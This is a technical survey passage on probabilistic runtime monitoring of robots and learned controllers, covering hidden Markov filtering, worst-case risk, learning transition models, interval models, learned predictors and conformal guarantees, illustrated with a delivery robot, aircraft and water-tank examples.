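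The probability of a violation with no time limit becomes informative once runs can end without a violation. Suppose that a robot in Nominal has a 0.05 chance per step of reaching the depot, where the trip ends, and stays in Nominal with probability 0.90 instead of 0.95. The same calculation then gives a 0.4 chance of a violation before the robot reaches the depot if it is now in Nominal, and 0.8 if it is drifting.

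### From gaps in a log to forecasts

*Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) computes the probability that a program satisfied its constraint when the monitor skipped part of the run. It starts from the forward algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models that is equivalent to filtering without the normalisation. The algorithm computes the joint probability of the observations so far and each possible current state. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives the belief.

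The extended algorithm runs on the product of the program's hidden Markov model and the automaton that checks the constraint. As long as the monitor observes every event, the automaton's state is certain. During a gap, the algorithm assigns probabilities to the events that might have occurred and to the automaton states they would lead to. If the number of missing events is unknown, it also averages over a probability distribution for the length of the gap.

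Suppose that after the first signal, the delivery robot's monitor loses both the signal and the map position for one step. During this gap it can only predict, so its belief becomes 0.746 in Nominal, 0.206 in Drifting and 0.048 in Violated. There is now a 4.8 per cent chance that the robot has already entered a zone unseen, and the monitor has to keep that probability in its belief.

The test case was a simulated Mars rover. The rule was that every command had to lead eventually to a success message, with no failure message for that command in between. The simulator produced 200 traces averaging 587 events each, and about half of the traces broke the rule. The researchers specified the structure of a six-state hidden Markov model by hand, estimated its probabilities from half of the traces and tested it on the other half. They then deleted 47 per cent of the events.

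Accuracy was measured by grouping the test traces by computed probability and comparing each group's average probability with the share of its traces that satisfied the rule. The average difference was 0.0205. When the rule was checked on only the observed events, as if none were missing, the average difference was 0.3135, about 15 times as large.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice. The log does not show which command a missing event belonged to, so the researchers assigned each gap to the right command by consulting the complete trace, which a real monitor would not have. The model also came from the same simulator as the test traces, although Stoller and colleagues argue that filling gaps requires a much less accurate model than predicting everything from scratch.

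According to *Monitoring with uncertainty*, the algorithm was also slow on long sequences of gaps because it repeatedly multiplied the same matrices. This was a problem because the method was meant to reduce the overhead of monitoring.

Adaptive Runtime Verification moved from judging the past to forecasting. In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, a summary that shares its title with the 2011 paper, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues describe a system that estimates how likely each monitored item is to violate its constraint in the near future and uses these estimates to decide which items to watch more closely. Other researchers kept to the original problem of missing events. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* describes an offline algorithm that determines whether a monitor can still give sound verdicts on a constraint when events go missing for a while.

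### When some choices have no probability

All of this assumes that every transition has a known probability. Junges and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2021 for the aircraft on its final approach. In their small version of the example, the aircraft passes through three zones on its way to the runway, and the vehicle is on the left, in the middle or on the right. The situation is very dangerous if the vehicle is in the middle when the aircraft is in the last zone. The perception module reports the vehicle's position and makes fewer errors as the aircraft gets closer.

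Suppose first that the vehicle always tries to cross and succeeds at each step with probability 1/2. The module reports "right" and then "middle". It reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle has moved to the middle, and with probability 1/3 if the vehicle is still on the right. Filtering gives a probability of 9/13 that the vehicle is in the middle and 4/13 that it is still on the right. If the next reading is "left", the belief that the vehicle has safely crossed rises to 0.999.

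But the driver might also wait. To find the worst case, Junges and colleagues consider every possible *scheduler*, a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Each scheduler turns the model into an ordinary Markov chain with its own belief and its own risk. The monitor reports the highest of these risks:

risk after the observations = max over schedulers of Σₛ belief(s) × r(s)

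Here r(s) is the risk from state s.

The delivery robot can have the same problem. Suppose that each street is either quiet or busy, that how often the robot will meet each type is unknown, and that busy streets raise the probability of moving from Nominal to Drifting from 0.05 to 0.15. After two signals, the belief in Drifting is 0.62 if both streets were quiet and 0.85 if both were busy. The worst-case risk over three steps, which assumes that future streets are busy too, is 38.6 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent in the original model.

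Taking the maximum may be too cautious, because it includes every scheduler that could have produced the observations, even one under which they would have been extremely unlikely. But the monitor doesn't have to guess the unknown choices, so it can't underestimate the risk by guessing wrong. This may also make worst-case reasoning useful as protection against an agent whose behaviour changes.

### Why the number of beliefs explodes

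With two hidden modes, the possible beliefs form an interval, and the monitor only has to update its two endpoints. In general, the beliefs form a polytope with one dimension fewer than the number of possible states. Risk is a weighted sum of the state probabilities, so its maximum is always at a corner of the polytope, and the monitor can ignore the interior.

The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues construct a model with n components, each holding an equal share of the belief. Every component has a high state and a low state, and an unknown choice determines which of the two receives the share. Any combination of high and low is possible, so a model with 2n + 1 states has 2ⁿ corners. With 61 states, the monitor would have to track more than a billion beliefs.

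Discarding beliefs that look harmless now can make the monitor understate the risk later. For a similar family of models, Junges and colleagues prove that whichever corner the monitor drops, some continuation of the run would have made that corner the riskiest one. Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also cause serious errors. In one of their examples, the monitor deletes a state with probability 1/4, the next observation could only have come from that state, and the monitor therefore treats the observation as impossible.

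### Unrolling the model

The number of beliefs explodes because filtering keeps every belief that might matter later, regardless of its risk. Junges and colleagues avoid this by including the risk from the start and solving a single problem over the whole observed sequence.

The method makes one copy of the model's states for each observation, so each path through the copies represents one possible history. From each state s in the last copy, the path goes to a "bad" end with probability r(s) and to a "good" end otherwise. If a path doesn't match the monitor's observations, the method sends it back to the beginning. The risk is then the highest probability of eventually reaching the bad end, over all ways of making the unknown choices.

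The original robot model, with a single signal, shows why the restarts work. An attempt produces the signal with probability 0.125 and restarts otherwise. The probability that an attempt produces the signal and goes on to the bad end is 0.095 × 0.0265 + 0.030 × 0.439 = 0.0157. Because failed attempts start over, the probability of eventually reaching the bad end is 0.0157 ÷ 0.125, or 12.5 per cent, the same as filtering gave.

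Finding the highest probability of reaching a given end is a standard problem that linear programming can solve in polynomial time. The computation doesn't require a list of beliefs because fixing one action for each state and time step is enough. However, the unrolled model grows with every observation, so memory use rises in proportion to the length of the run.

Junges and colleagues tried both methods on larger versions of the landing problem, on robots that may run out of battery before they recharge (*Refuel*) and on robots that have to avoid another robot (*Evade*). Each benchmark had 50 simulated runs. A method failed on a run if it took longer than one second on any observation, using a single core of a laptop. The table gives the number of runs that each method was still following after 100 and 500 observations:

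| Benchmark | States | Filtering, 100 / 500 | Unrolling, 100 / 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Airport, two-state sensor | 20,232 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Airport, two-state sensor, larger | 41,820 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 11 |
| Refuel, simple sensor | 45,073 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Refuel, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 46 |
| Evade, hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 45 |
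| Evade, limited view | 1,001 | 26 / 25 | 50 / 50 |
| Evade, limited view, larger | 2,161 | 1 / 1 | 50 / 49 |

Where the methods kept up, filtering averaged at most 0.06 seconds per observation and unrolling at most 0.14 seconds at these two points.

Whether filtering succeeds depends far more on how many states remain possible after the observations, and on how strongly the unknown choices affect the belief, than on the size of the model. Filtering easily handled a model with 377,101 states but failed on one with 2,161. In the simple airport model, the unknown choices hardly affect the belief, and the monitor had to keep only 4.5 beliefs on average after 100 observations. Even there, filtering completed none of the 50 runs when the monitor did not remove the interior beliefs.

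The unrolling column shows results for an exact solver. A faster, approximate solver followed all 50 runs of the larger two-state airport model to the end, but only 35 runs of the larger limited-view model. Such solvers have numerical problems when the observed sequence is very unlikely.

These tests measure speed. The simulator generated every run from the same model that the monitor used, so the results don't show how well the computed risks would match those of a real aircraft. Skurka and colleagues later adapted unrolling to interval hidden Markov models, whose transition probabilities are known only within bounds.

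### Doing the work before the run

A small onboard computer may be too slow for either method. Van der Maas and Junges do all of the inference at the design stage and use a finite automaton for the monitoring. Their example is a car that starts on a dry road. At the next step it is on ice with probability 9/10 and off the road with probability 1/10. From ice, it stays on ice with probability 1/4, leaves the road with probability 1/4, and returns to a dry stretch with probability 1/2. A car that has left the road stays off it. The sensor recognises dry road but cannot tell whether the car is on ice or off the road.

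After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 1/10. After "dry, icy, icy" there are three possible histories, with probabilities 9/40 for ice twice, 9/40 for ice and then off the road, and 4/40 for off the road from the first step. The car is off the road in the last two, so the probability is 13/22, or about 0.59. With an alarm threshold of 0.25 and at most three readings, the rule "raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row" gives exactly the right alarms, so the car doesn't need to compute probabilities on board.

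Nobody can guess the rule for realistic models, so van der Maas and Junges use a program that learns the automaton and then checks it against the hidden Markov model. Checking is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their prototype still produced automata provably correct on 10²² observation sequences, for models with thousands of states. The proof covers only sequences up to a chosen length, and it assumes that the hidden Markov model is correct. Increasing that length slows the check considerably.

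Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, compute only the backward part in advance. Before the run, a model checker finds the worst-case risk from every state of a simplified model and stores it in a table. During the run, the system's existing state estimator supplies a belief, and the monitor averages the stored risks, weighted by that belief. The calculation is the same as for the delivery robot, except that the table allows for unknown choices and the belief comes from a separate component.

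The test system has two simulated water tanks, which must neither run dry nor overflow within the next ten steps. The sensors are noisy and sometimes falsely report that a tank is empty or full. The table needed 51,005 entries, and a server with 80 processors took about 24 hours to fill it. In 500 trials of 50 steps, a tank ran dry or overflowed 74 times.

Comparing three versions of the monitor shows how much the full belief helps. One used only the estimator's average water level, one used the full belief, and one used the true level, which a real monitor could not access. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the predicted probability of staying safe and the actual frequency. *AUC* is the probability that the monitor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen unsafe moment than to a randomly chosen safe one.

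| The monitor used | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average level only | 0.0157 | 0.828 |
| Whole belief | 0.0025 | 0.867 |
| True level | 0.0129 | 0.870 |

### What the guarantee assumes

Cleaveland and colleagues also prove, under three assumptions, that their monitor is *conservative*. This means that among all the moments when the monitor reports a risk of, say, 0.2, a violation follows at most 20 per cent of the time. They express the guarantee in terms of the probability of staying safe instead of the risk.

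One is that the simplified model never understates the risk from any state. The construction ensures this for the water dynamics, because the model allows every move that the real tanks could make. The probabilities of sensor errors, however, come from 100 simulated trials and describe average behaviour, so Cleaveland and colleagues call the whole model likely to be conservative and do not claim a proof. As a check, they look at the monitor that knew the true water level. Its errors were small, but over a third of its calibration error came from cases in which it rated the tanks safer than they were.

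The estimator must also be calibrated, so that when it gives a state probability 0.3, the system is in that state 30 per cent of the time. The paper defines calibration for one state at a time, but the proof needs a stronger condition. For example, an estimator might always narrow the possibilities to two of three states, A, B and C, and give each 0.5. When the choice is between A and B, A might be the true state 60 per cent of the time, and likewise B against C and C against A. If the three pairs are equally common, every state meets the paper's definition, because it is the true state in half of the cases where it gets 0.5. Yet if A is more dangerous than B, the monitor understates the risk whenever the possibilities are A and B. The proof works if the belief is calibrated as a whole, meaning that whenever the estimator reports a given set of probabilities, the true states occur in those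 proportions.

The remaining assumption is that once the true state is fixed, the monitor's output gives no further information about safety. This is doubtful for the water tanks, because the controller acts on the estimated level. If the estimate is wrong, the controller may fill the wrong tank, so the risk can differ between two moments with the same true level. There is a hint of this in the table, where the monitor with the whole belief did almost as well as the one that knew the true level. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the belief may contain information about how well the estimator will perform over the next few steps. If they are right, the assumption fails in their test case. An engineer could fix this by including the estimator's belief in the model's state, but this would require a much larger table.

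## Learning the model from recorded runs, and predicting without one

The delivery robot's transition table is invented. For a real robot, an engineer usually has to estimate the probabilities from recorded runs. Some researchers skip the table and train a predictor that maps the monitor's observations directly to a forecast.

### Counting transitions

Suppose that the recordings show the robot's true mode at every step, as a simulator's log can. The natural estimate of a transition probability is then a share of visits:

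estimate of P(i, j) = nᵢⱼ ÷ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of times the recorded robot was in state i and then took another step, and nᵢⱼ is the number of times that step led to j.

Small counts give poor estimates. Suppose the log contains 40 visits to Drifting, of which 5 lead to Violated, 5 to Nominal and 30 back to Drifting. The estimated probability of a violation at the next step is 0.125, while the true value is 0.20. Even if the rest of the table is correct, the three-step risk from Drifting comes out at 29 per cent instead of 43.9. An underestimate at least this large occurs in about one in six samples of 40 visits.

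With 10 visits there is an 11 per cent chance of seeing no violation at all. The estimate is then exactly zero, and the monitor will report zero risk for as long as it uses the model. *Additive smoothing* prevents this by adding a small number a to every count:

estimate of P(i, j) = (nᵢⱼ + a) ÷ (nᵢ + k × a)

where k is the number of possible next states. This amounts to pretending that the log contained a extra moves to each of them. If the 10 visits led twice to Nominal and eight times back to Drifting, a = 1 gives Violated a probability of 1/13, or about 0.077.

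But the choice of a largely determines the risk. With a = 1 the three-step risk from Drifting is 17 per cent, and with a = 0.1 it is 2 per cent. Smoothing also works badly in large models. If a state has 1,000 possible successors and each of the 50 recorded visits led to one of the same five, a = 1 assigns about 95 per cent of the probability to the 995 that never occurred. It's better to count only physically possible moves in k, and to use a smaller a.

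### When the recordings do not show the state

A log from a real robot would contain the proximity signal but not the mode, so there would be no transitions to count. The *Baum-Welch algorithm* starts from a guess at all the probabilities and uses it to estimate how often each transition occurred in the log. It then treats these expected counts as real ones, divides as before to get new probabilities, and repeats the process with those. This is a case of *expectation-maximisation*, a general method for fitting models with hidden variables. No round makes the recorded observations less probable under the model.

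The expected counts for each step use the whole run, including what happened after that step. For example, a run might start in Nominal and produce two signals in a row without a violation. After the first signal, filtering gave Drifting a probability of 0.24. The second signal raises the probability that the robot was already drifting at the first to 0.52, because a drifting robot is much more likely to produce another signal. Over both steps, the algorithm expects 1.48 steps that begin in Nominal, of which 0.64 end in Drifting. If this run were the whole log, one round of the algorithm would raise the estimated probability of starting to drift from 0.05 to 0.43.

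More data would fix that error, but the algorithm can also settle on a solution that is better only than those close to it, and which one it reaches depends on the first guess. Skurka and colleagues describe earlier methods of learning Markov models with Baum-Welch, including the one in Prevent, as highly sensitive to this guess. The two hidden states also may not match the engineer's idea of Nominal and Drifting, because the algorithm looks for whatever division best explains the signals, which might be between quiet streets and busy ones.

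### What a sample bound promises

An engineer may want to know how many visits are enough. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound answers in terms of two numbers, a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. With enough data, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single transition probability, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of visits:

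n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 visits to the state, and an error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445. The delivery robot spends an average of 5 steps in Drifting before it enters a pedestrian zone, so 738 visits take roughly 150 runs. Each run ends in a violation, which is a good reason to collect the data in a simulator.

Estimating many probabilities at once requires fewer extra visits than one might expect. For the estimates of 1,000 transition probabilities all to be within 0.05 of the true values, again with 95 per cent confidence, 2,120 visits to each state are enough. Reaching that number is difficult for some states because they hardly ever occur.

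An error of 0.05 may also be too large to be useful. The true probability of moving from Nominal to Drifting is 0.05, so an estimate within the bound could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. An estimate of 0 gives a three-step risk from Nominal of 0 per cent, and an estimate of 0.10 gives 5.2 per cent. The correct figure is 2.7 per cent.

The bound does not cover errors caused by a wrong abstraction. If the engineer merges Nominal and Drifting into Outside, more data will only give a more precise estimate of the misleading figure of 0.03. The calculation also treats visits to a state as independent draws from the same distribution, an assumption that follows from the Markov property and fails if that property does not hold.

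### Rare violations

It takes about 30,000 trips without a violation to be 95 per cent sure that no more than one trip in 10,000 ends in one. If the rate is one in 10,000, estimating it with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value takes about a million trips, which would contain about 100 violations.

Breaking the violation down into likelier steps may not improve on counting violations directly. Suppose that a violation requires four mishaps in a row, and that each has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has happened. A typical log of 10,000 trips has 1,000 with the first mishap, 100 with the second, 10 with the third and 1 with the fourth. Multiplying the four estimated probabilities gives 1/10,000, which is the number of violations divided by the number of trips, because all the other counts cancel. The estimate for the last step is also based on only the 10 trips that reached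 the third mishap.

The decomposition is useful if a simulator can start from the middle of a trip. Running 1,000 short simulations from each of the four stages gives a standard error of about 19 per cent of the true rate, whereas 4,000 complete trips would probably contain no violations.

*Importance sampling* starts every trip at the beginning but makes the dangerous circumstances more common. Suppose a street is crowded on one trip in 1,000, a tenth of those trips end in a violation, and no others do. The engineer makes the street crowded on half of the simulated trips and gives each crowded trip a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the change. A run of 1,000 simulated trips will produce about 50 violations, and 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 gives the true rate of 0.0001. The standard error is about 14 per cent of that rate. Plain simulation would need over half a million trips to match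 it.

This works only if the engineer guessed the cause correctly. An uncrowded trip has a weight of about 2, so a single violation on an uncrowded street would add 0.002 to the estimate, twenty times the true rate. The engineer must also know the original probability of whatever the simulator changes. Skurka and colleagues mention a 2019 extension of Prevent that learns from rare events in this way, but rule it out for their own setting because it depends on a modified simulation in which rare events have a known, higher likelihood.

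### Intervals in place of point probabilities

A point estimate of a transition probability, such as 0.125, doesn't show whether it comes from 40 visits or 40,000. Skurka and colleagues instead keep a lower and an upper bound for every transition probability, in what they call an *interval hidden Markov model*. Every ordinary hidden Markov model whose probabilities lie within the bounds is a permitted model. A state that the simulator has rarely visited keeps wide bounds, so the bounds show where the model had little data.

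Each transition starts with an interval that excludes almost nothing, from ε to 1 − ε for some small ε. It also has two *strengths*, a lower and an upper one, which express how many past visits the current interval counts for. When new runs arrive, each bound moves towards the newly observed frequency:

new bound = (strength × old bound + observed moves) ÷ (strength + observed visits)

The rule uses the upper strength if all the frequencies observed from a state fit the existing intervals, and the lower one if any don't. The lower strength gives the old interval less weight, so the surprising data have more effect. Both strengths then grow by the number of new visits.

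For the delivery robot, suppose the probability of moving from Drifting to Violated has a starting interval of 0.01 to 0.99, with strengths of 5 and 10. After the 40 visits with 5 violations, the lower bound is (10 × 0.01 + 5) ÷ 50 = 0.102 and the upper bound is (10 × 0.99 + 5) ÷ 50 = 0.298. The point estimate of 0.125 was too low, but the interval contains the true value of 0.20.

The monitor then reports the highest risk that any permitted model gives for the observations so far. In the paper's small example, the system starts in a blue state and moves to one of two orange states, which look alike to the monitor. One of the orange states is a violation, and the probability of moving there is between 0.1 and 0.3. After the observations "blue, orange", the permitted models give risks from 0.1 to 0.3, so the monitor reports 0.3. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor *cautious* if it never reports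 less risk than the *ideal monitor*, which filters with the true probabilities. They prove that their monitor is cautious whenever the true model is permitted.

The update rule doesn't ensure that an interval contains the true probability after a finite number of samples. Skurka and colleagues prove only that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples tends to infinity. An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the number of visits, whereas the random error in an observed frequency shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. With the strengths above, the robot's interval contains the true 0.20 about 73 per cent of the time after a first batch of 40 visits, but only about 27 per cent of the time after a first batch of 1,000. After 1,000 visits the interval is about 0.01 wide, and a true value outside it is usually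 close to it. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the monitor is cautious in practice.

### Sampling where the model is poorly known

Ordinary simulation mostly revisits common states, whose intervals are already narrow. Skurka and colleagues therefore choose where to simulate next by looking at the monitor's output. Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. Sample some observation sequences from the system, and compute the lowest and the highest risk that the permitted models allow for each.
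2. Stop if the average gap between the two is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, take the sequences with a wide gap, cut them off at various points, and pick states that the system could have been in at those points.
4. Run the simulator from these states, update the intervals with the new runs, and start again with the unresolved sequences and some fresh ones.

Unlike importance sampling, this method needs no weights for the transition counts. Each row of the transition table describes only what happens after the system is in a given state, so it doesn't matter how the system got there. The method does need a simulator that reveals the true states and can start from any of them, so an archive of old runs isn't enough.

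Skurka and colleagues also tried a variant that first checks whether the gap is wide because the system's current state is uncertain or because the danger of that state is uncertain, then samples the part responsible. On average it did only marginally better.

### How the interval models performed

The study used these benchmarks, mostly adapted from earlier work by the same researchers and their colleagues:

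| Benchmark | Task | States | Transitions | Observations | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnL-10x10 | Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| evadeV-5-3 | Avoid another robot | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| evadeV-6-3 | Avoid another robot | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| airport-A-7-10-10 | Land an aircraft | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| airport-A-7-40-20 | Land an aircraft | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
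| airport-B-7-40-20 | Land an aircraft, more sensor noise detail | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

The researchers ran every method 10 times on each benchmark and tested the resulting monitors on 500 observation sequences, or 200 for the two largest models. Because they had the true models, they could compute the ideal monitor's risk for comparison.

On evadeV-5-3, a hidden Markov model with point estimates from simple counting understated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval model almost never did. Most of the point model's errors were small, though. Skurka and colleagues also compute the share of violations that a monitor misses and its false-alarm rate at every alarm threshold from 0 to 1, and average each over all the thresholds. The ideal monitor misses 76.1 per cent of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 17.0 per cent. (The misses look high because the average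 includes thresholds near 1, at which hardly anything triggers an alarm.) The point model's figures are almost identical, at 76.1 and 17.1 per cent, and the interval model's are 70.6 and 21.4 per cent. The interval model is therefore less like the ideal monitor on this benchmark. Its errors are nearly all on the safe side, but it raises more false alarms.

The case for intervals is stronger when a dangerous region is rarely visited. Skurka and colleagues built an extra benchmark, unlikely-15, from 15 sections that are progressively harder to reach. The point model had learned those sections from a few visits and sometimes rated high-risk sequences as low-risk. The interval model had wide intervals there and overestimated the risk.

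Directed sampling helped by varying amounts. On a simplified version of evadeV-6-3, the final monitor's risk differed from the ideal by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.075 for an interval model trained on the same amount of undirected data. Directed sampling matched the undirected model's accuracy after exploring about two thirds as many states. It barely helped on airport-A-7-10-10, where the two differences were 0.012 and 0.014.

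There were also clear failures. For four of the benchmarks, the researchers made a *coarse* version by withholding some of the system's variables from the learner. The convergence proof doesn't cover these versions, because it assumes the learned model has the true system's states. On coarse snakes and ladders, the interval model understated the risk for a significant number of sequences, though for fewer than the point model, and at some thresholds it missed more violations than the ideal monitor. More data may not fix this. If the delivery robot's model has only the state Outside, its interval for entering a zone will narrow towards 0.03 as data accumulates, and a drifting robot's true probability of 0.20 will be far above the upper bound.

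On the two largest benchmarks, all the monitors from every method were far from the ideal. Learning the full airport-B model did not finish within 12 hours, so the only results are for its coarse version. Skurka and colleagues suspect that their stopping threshold was too lenient and that violations were much rarer in these models. They draw no strong conclusions from these benchmarks, although the interval models again erred on the safe side. The larger benchmark has 21,520 states, which is small for a model of a real aircraft and its surroundings.

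The more cautious interval monitor also takes more computing time. On evadeV-6-3, with 12 observations and a horizon of 20 steps, it took 20 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 1.8 for the point model and 0.003 for a simple regression. That is still fast enough for a delivery robot that updates its risk a few times per second. Learning the interval model took 110 seconds with directed sampling and 220 without, compared with 9 for the point model. The researchers had not tried to optimise the speed of either learning or monitoring.

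### Random forests on an agent's own estimates

An alternative is to collect runs, label each as safe or unsafe, and train a classifier to predict the label of a run still in progress. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. Its monitor uses only the agent's *Q-values*, which are its estimates of the reward from each action it could take next.

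SMARLA divides every Q-value by a chosen number d and rounds up. It groups states into one abstract state if all their rounded values match. In a simulated motorway task, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136. The monitor represents a run as a list of ones and zeros showing which abstract states have occurred so far, but not their order. A *random forest*, a collection of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data, estimates the probability of a violation from this list. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval around that probability reaches 50 per cent.

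Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new runs of each of three tasks:

| Task | Training runs (unsafe) | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole: balance a pole on a cart | 2,200 (215) | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 steps |
| Mountain-Car: drive out of a valley | 2,200 (279) | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 steps |
| Highway: avoid other cars | 4,000 (222) | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 steps |

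The first two results are excellent, but both tasks are simple physical systems with two or four state variables, in which a bad start may settle the outcome early. In Highway, which has other drivers and a limited view, SMARLA missed a third of the collisions and raised more false alarms than correct ones. The reported precision for this task is still about 96 per cent because it averages over safe and unsafe runs in proportion to their numbers, and about 94 per cent of the runs were safe. Counting how often each abstract state occurred, instead of only whether it did, improved accuracy late in a run but raised false alarms to 67.

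The confidence interval measures how much the trees disagree, divided by the square root of their number, so adding trees would narrow it without any new data. It can serve as an adjustable safety margin, but it doesn't show how far the predicted probability may be from the true one.

### Forecasting the distance to a violation

A label of "safe" or "unsafe" does not record how close a run came to breaking the constraint. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) instead predict a number, the *safety metric*. One of their constraints is that a taxiing aircraft, which steers using a neural network's reading of camera images, must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. The safety metric for this constraint is the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline in metres minus 5, so it reaches zero when the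 aircraft breaks the constraint.

A neural network forecasts this metric over the next three seconds, roughly the minimum time a person needs to take over. Its inputs are the metric's recent values, the camera network's recent outputs, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. The forecast is a probability distribution, so the monitor can use a pessimistic value from it, such as the one the metric has a 97.5 per cent chance of staying below. The monitor predicts a violation if this value reaches zero at any point in that time.

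Sharifi and colleagues trained four kinds of forecasting network on 1,996 simulated taxiing runs of about 200 seconds each, and on 175 short stretches of simulated driving. They scored each forecast with a loss that depends on the quantile. At 97.5 per cent, a forecast that is too low costs 39 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Lower scores are better:

| Network | Aircraft's distance | Aircraft's heading | Car's distance |
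|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.003 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| DeepAR | 0.009 | 0.196 | 0.090 |
| MQCNN | 0.023 | 0.316 | 0.077 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.024 | 0.458 | 0.097 |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that reads the whole recent history at once, did best at this quantile in all three cases. Its lead was modest on the small driving data set, where DeepAR, which forecasts one step at a time, was more accurate for the median. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that the Transformer was also the most accurate at predicting imminent violations, and that it used an acceptable amount of time and memory.

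The very low error for the aircraft's distance probably overstates how well the method works. In many simulations the camera network mistook an imaginary line more than 5 metres off centre for the centreline, and the aircraft kept following it. By then the violation had already happened, and the next three seconds were easy to forecast. The forecaster was also trained on the earlier part of each run and tested on the later part, so the scores don't measure how it would do on a new run. And the monitor receives the aircraft's true past distances, which make the trend plain, whereas the delivery robot's monitor has no such measurement of drifting.

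### Conformal prediction

Neither of these predictors has a guarantee about its errors, but *conformal prediction* can add one to almost any predictor. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) review their use of it in monitoring in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*. They train a neural network to imitate a slow but reliable procedure, such as a simulator or a model checker, that determines whether a given state leads to a violation. They hold out some labelled cases from training and use them for calibration.

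The method gives each calibration case a score for how badly the network did, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose there are 99 such cases, and the network gives a new run a probability of 0.93 for "safe" and 0.07 for "violation". If "violation" were correct, the new run's score would be 0.93. If only three of the calibration scores are at least that high, then counting the new run makes 4 in 100, or 4 per cent. At a tolerated error of 5 per cent, the method rules out "violation" and answers "safe". At 1 per cent, it can't rule out either answer and returns both, and the monitor can treat the case as unreliable.

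The returned set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with at least the chosen probability, here 95 per cent. This holds for finite samples and however poor the network is, because a poor network produces more ambiguous answers. But the 95 per cent is an average over all runs, so if 5 per cent of runs end in a violation, a monitor that always answers "safe" meets the target while missing every violation.

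A variant calibrates separately for each answer, so that the guarantee also covers the runs that end in violations. It needs enough recorded violations, which are hard to collect when violations are rare. With a tolerated error of 5 per cent, the method can never rule out "violation" with fewer than 19 of them for calibration, because the new run would then make up more than 5 per cent of the group containing it and the recorded violations. At one violation in 10,000 trips, collecting 19 takes about 190,000 trips.

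The calibration cases and the new case must also be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent runs satisfy this, but a monitor receives successive moments of one run, which aren't exchangeable because each moment depends on the one before. Cairoli and colleagues point to adaptations for sequential data that restore the guarantee. Adaptive versions also exist for systems that change after deployment.

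The method handles noisy, partial observations only for deterministic systems, in which the present state determines the future. A version for random behaviour simulates many futures from each training state and learns to predict quantiles of the outcome, but it takes the full state as its input. The delivery robot has both hidden modes and random behaviour, a combination that Cairoli and colleagues leave open.

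### Is a model better than a predictor?

Skurka and colleagues compared their interval monitor with two monitors that have no explicit model. One was a regression, and the other was an earlier conformal monitor by Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti. Both received as many samples as the interval learner had used. The table gives the percentage of violations missed and the false-alarm rate, each averaged over all thresholds:

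| Monitor | airport-A-7-10-10 | Coarse airport-A-7-10-10 | Coarse SnL-10x10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5 / 16.4 | 71.3 / 16.7 | 68.9 / 4.3 |
| Interval model | 71.3 / 17.4 | 67.5 / 19.7 | 67.1 / 5.3 |
| Regression | 74.8 / 16.5 | 75.4 / 17.2 | 86.6 / 6.3 |
| Conformal | 38.3 / 50.3 | 31.7 / 59.1 | 50.6 / 49.3 |

The interval model is closest to the ideal overall, and Skurka and colleagues conclude that monitors without a model lack accuracy and compromise safety. The safety criticism fits the regression, which missed more violations than the ideal monitor in all three cases, but not the conformal monitor, which missed far fewer. The conformal monitor's problem was its false alarm rate of about one half, because an operator would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

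The conditions favoured the interval model. Every benchmark is itself a Markov model, and except in the coarse versions, the learner knew the model's states and possible transitions, so it only had to estimate the probabilities. Its training runs also showed the true states, while the other two monitors had to learn from observations alone. The conformal monitor also faced random behaviour that it was not designed to handle, which Skurka and colleagues blame for its poor accuracy.

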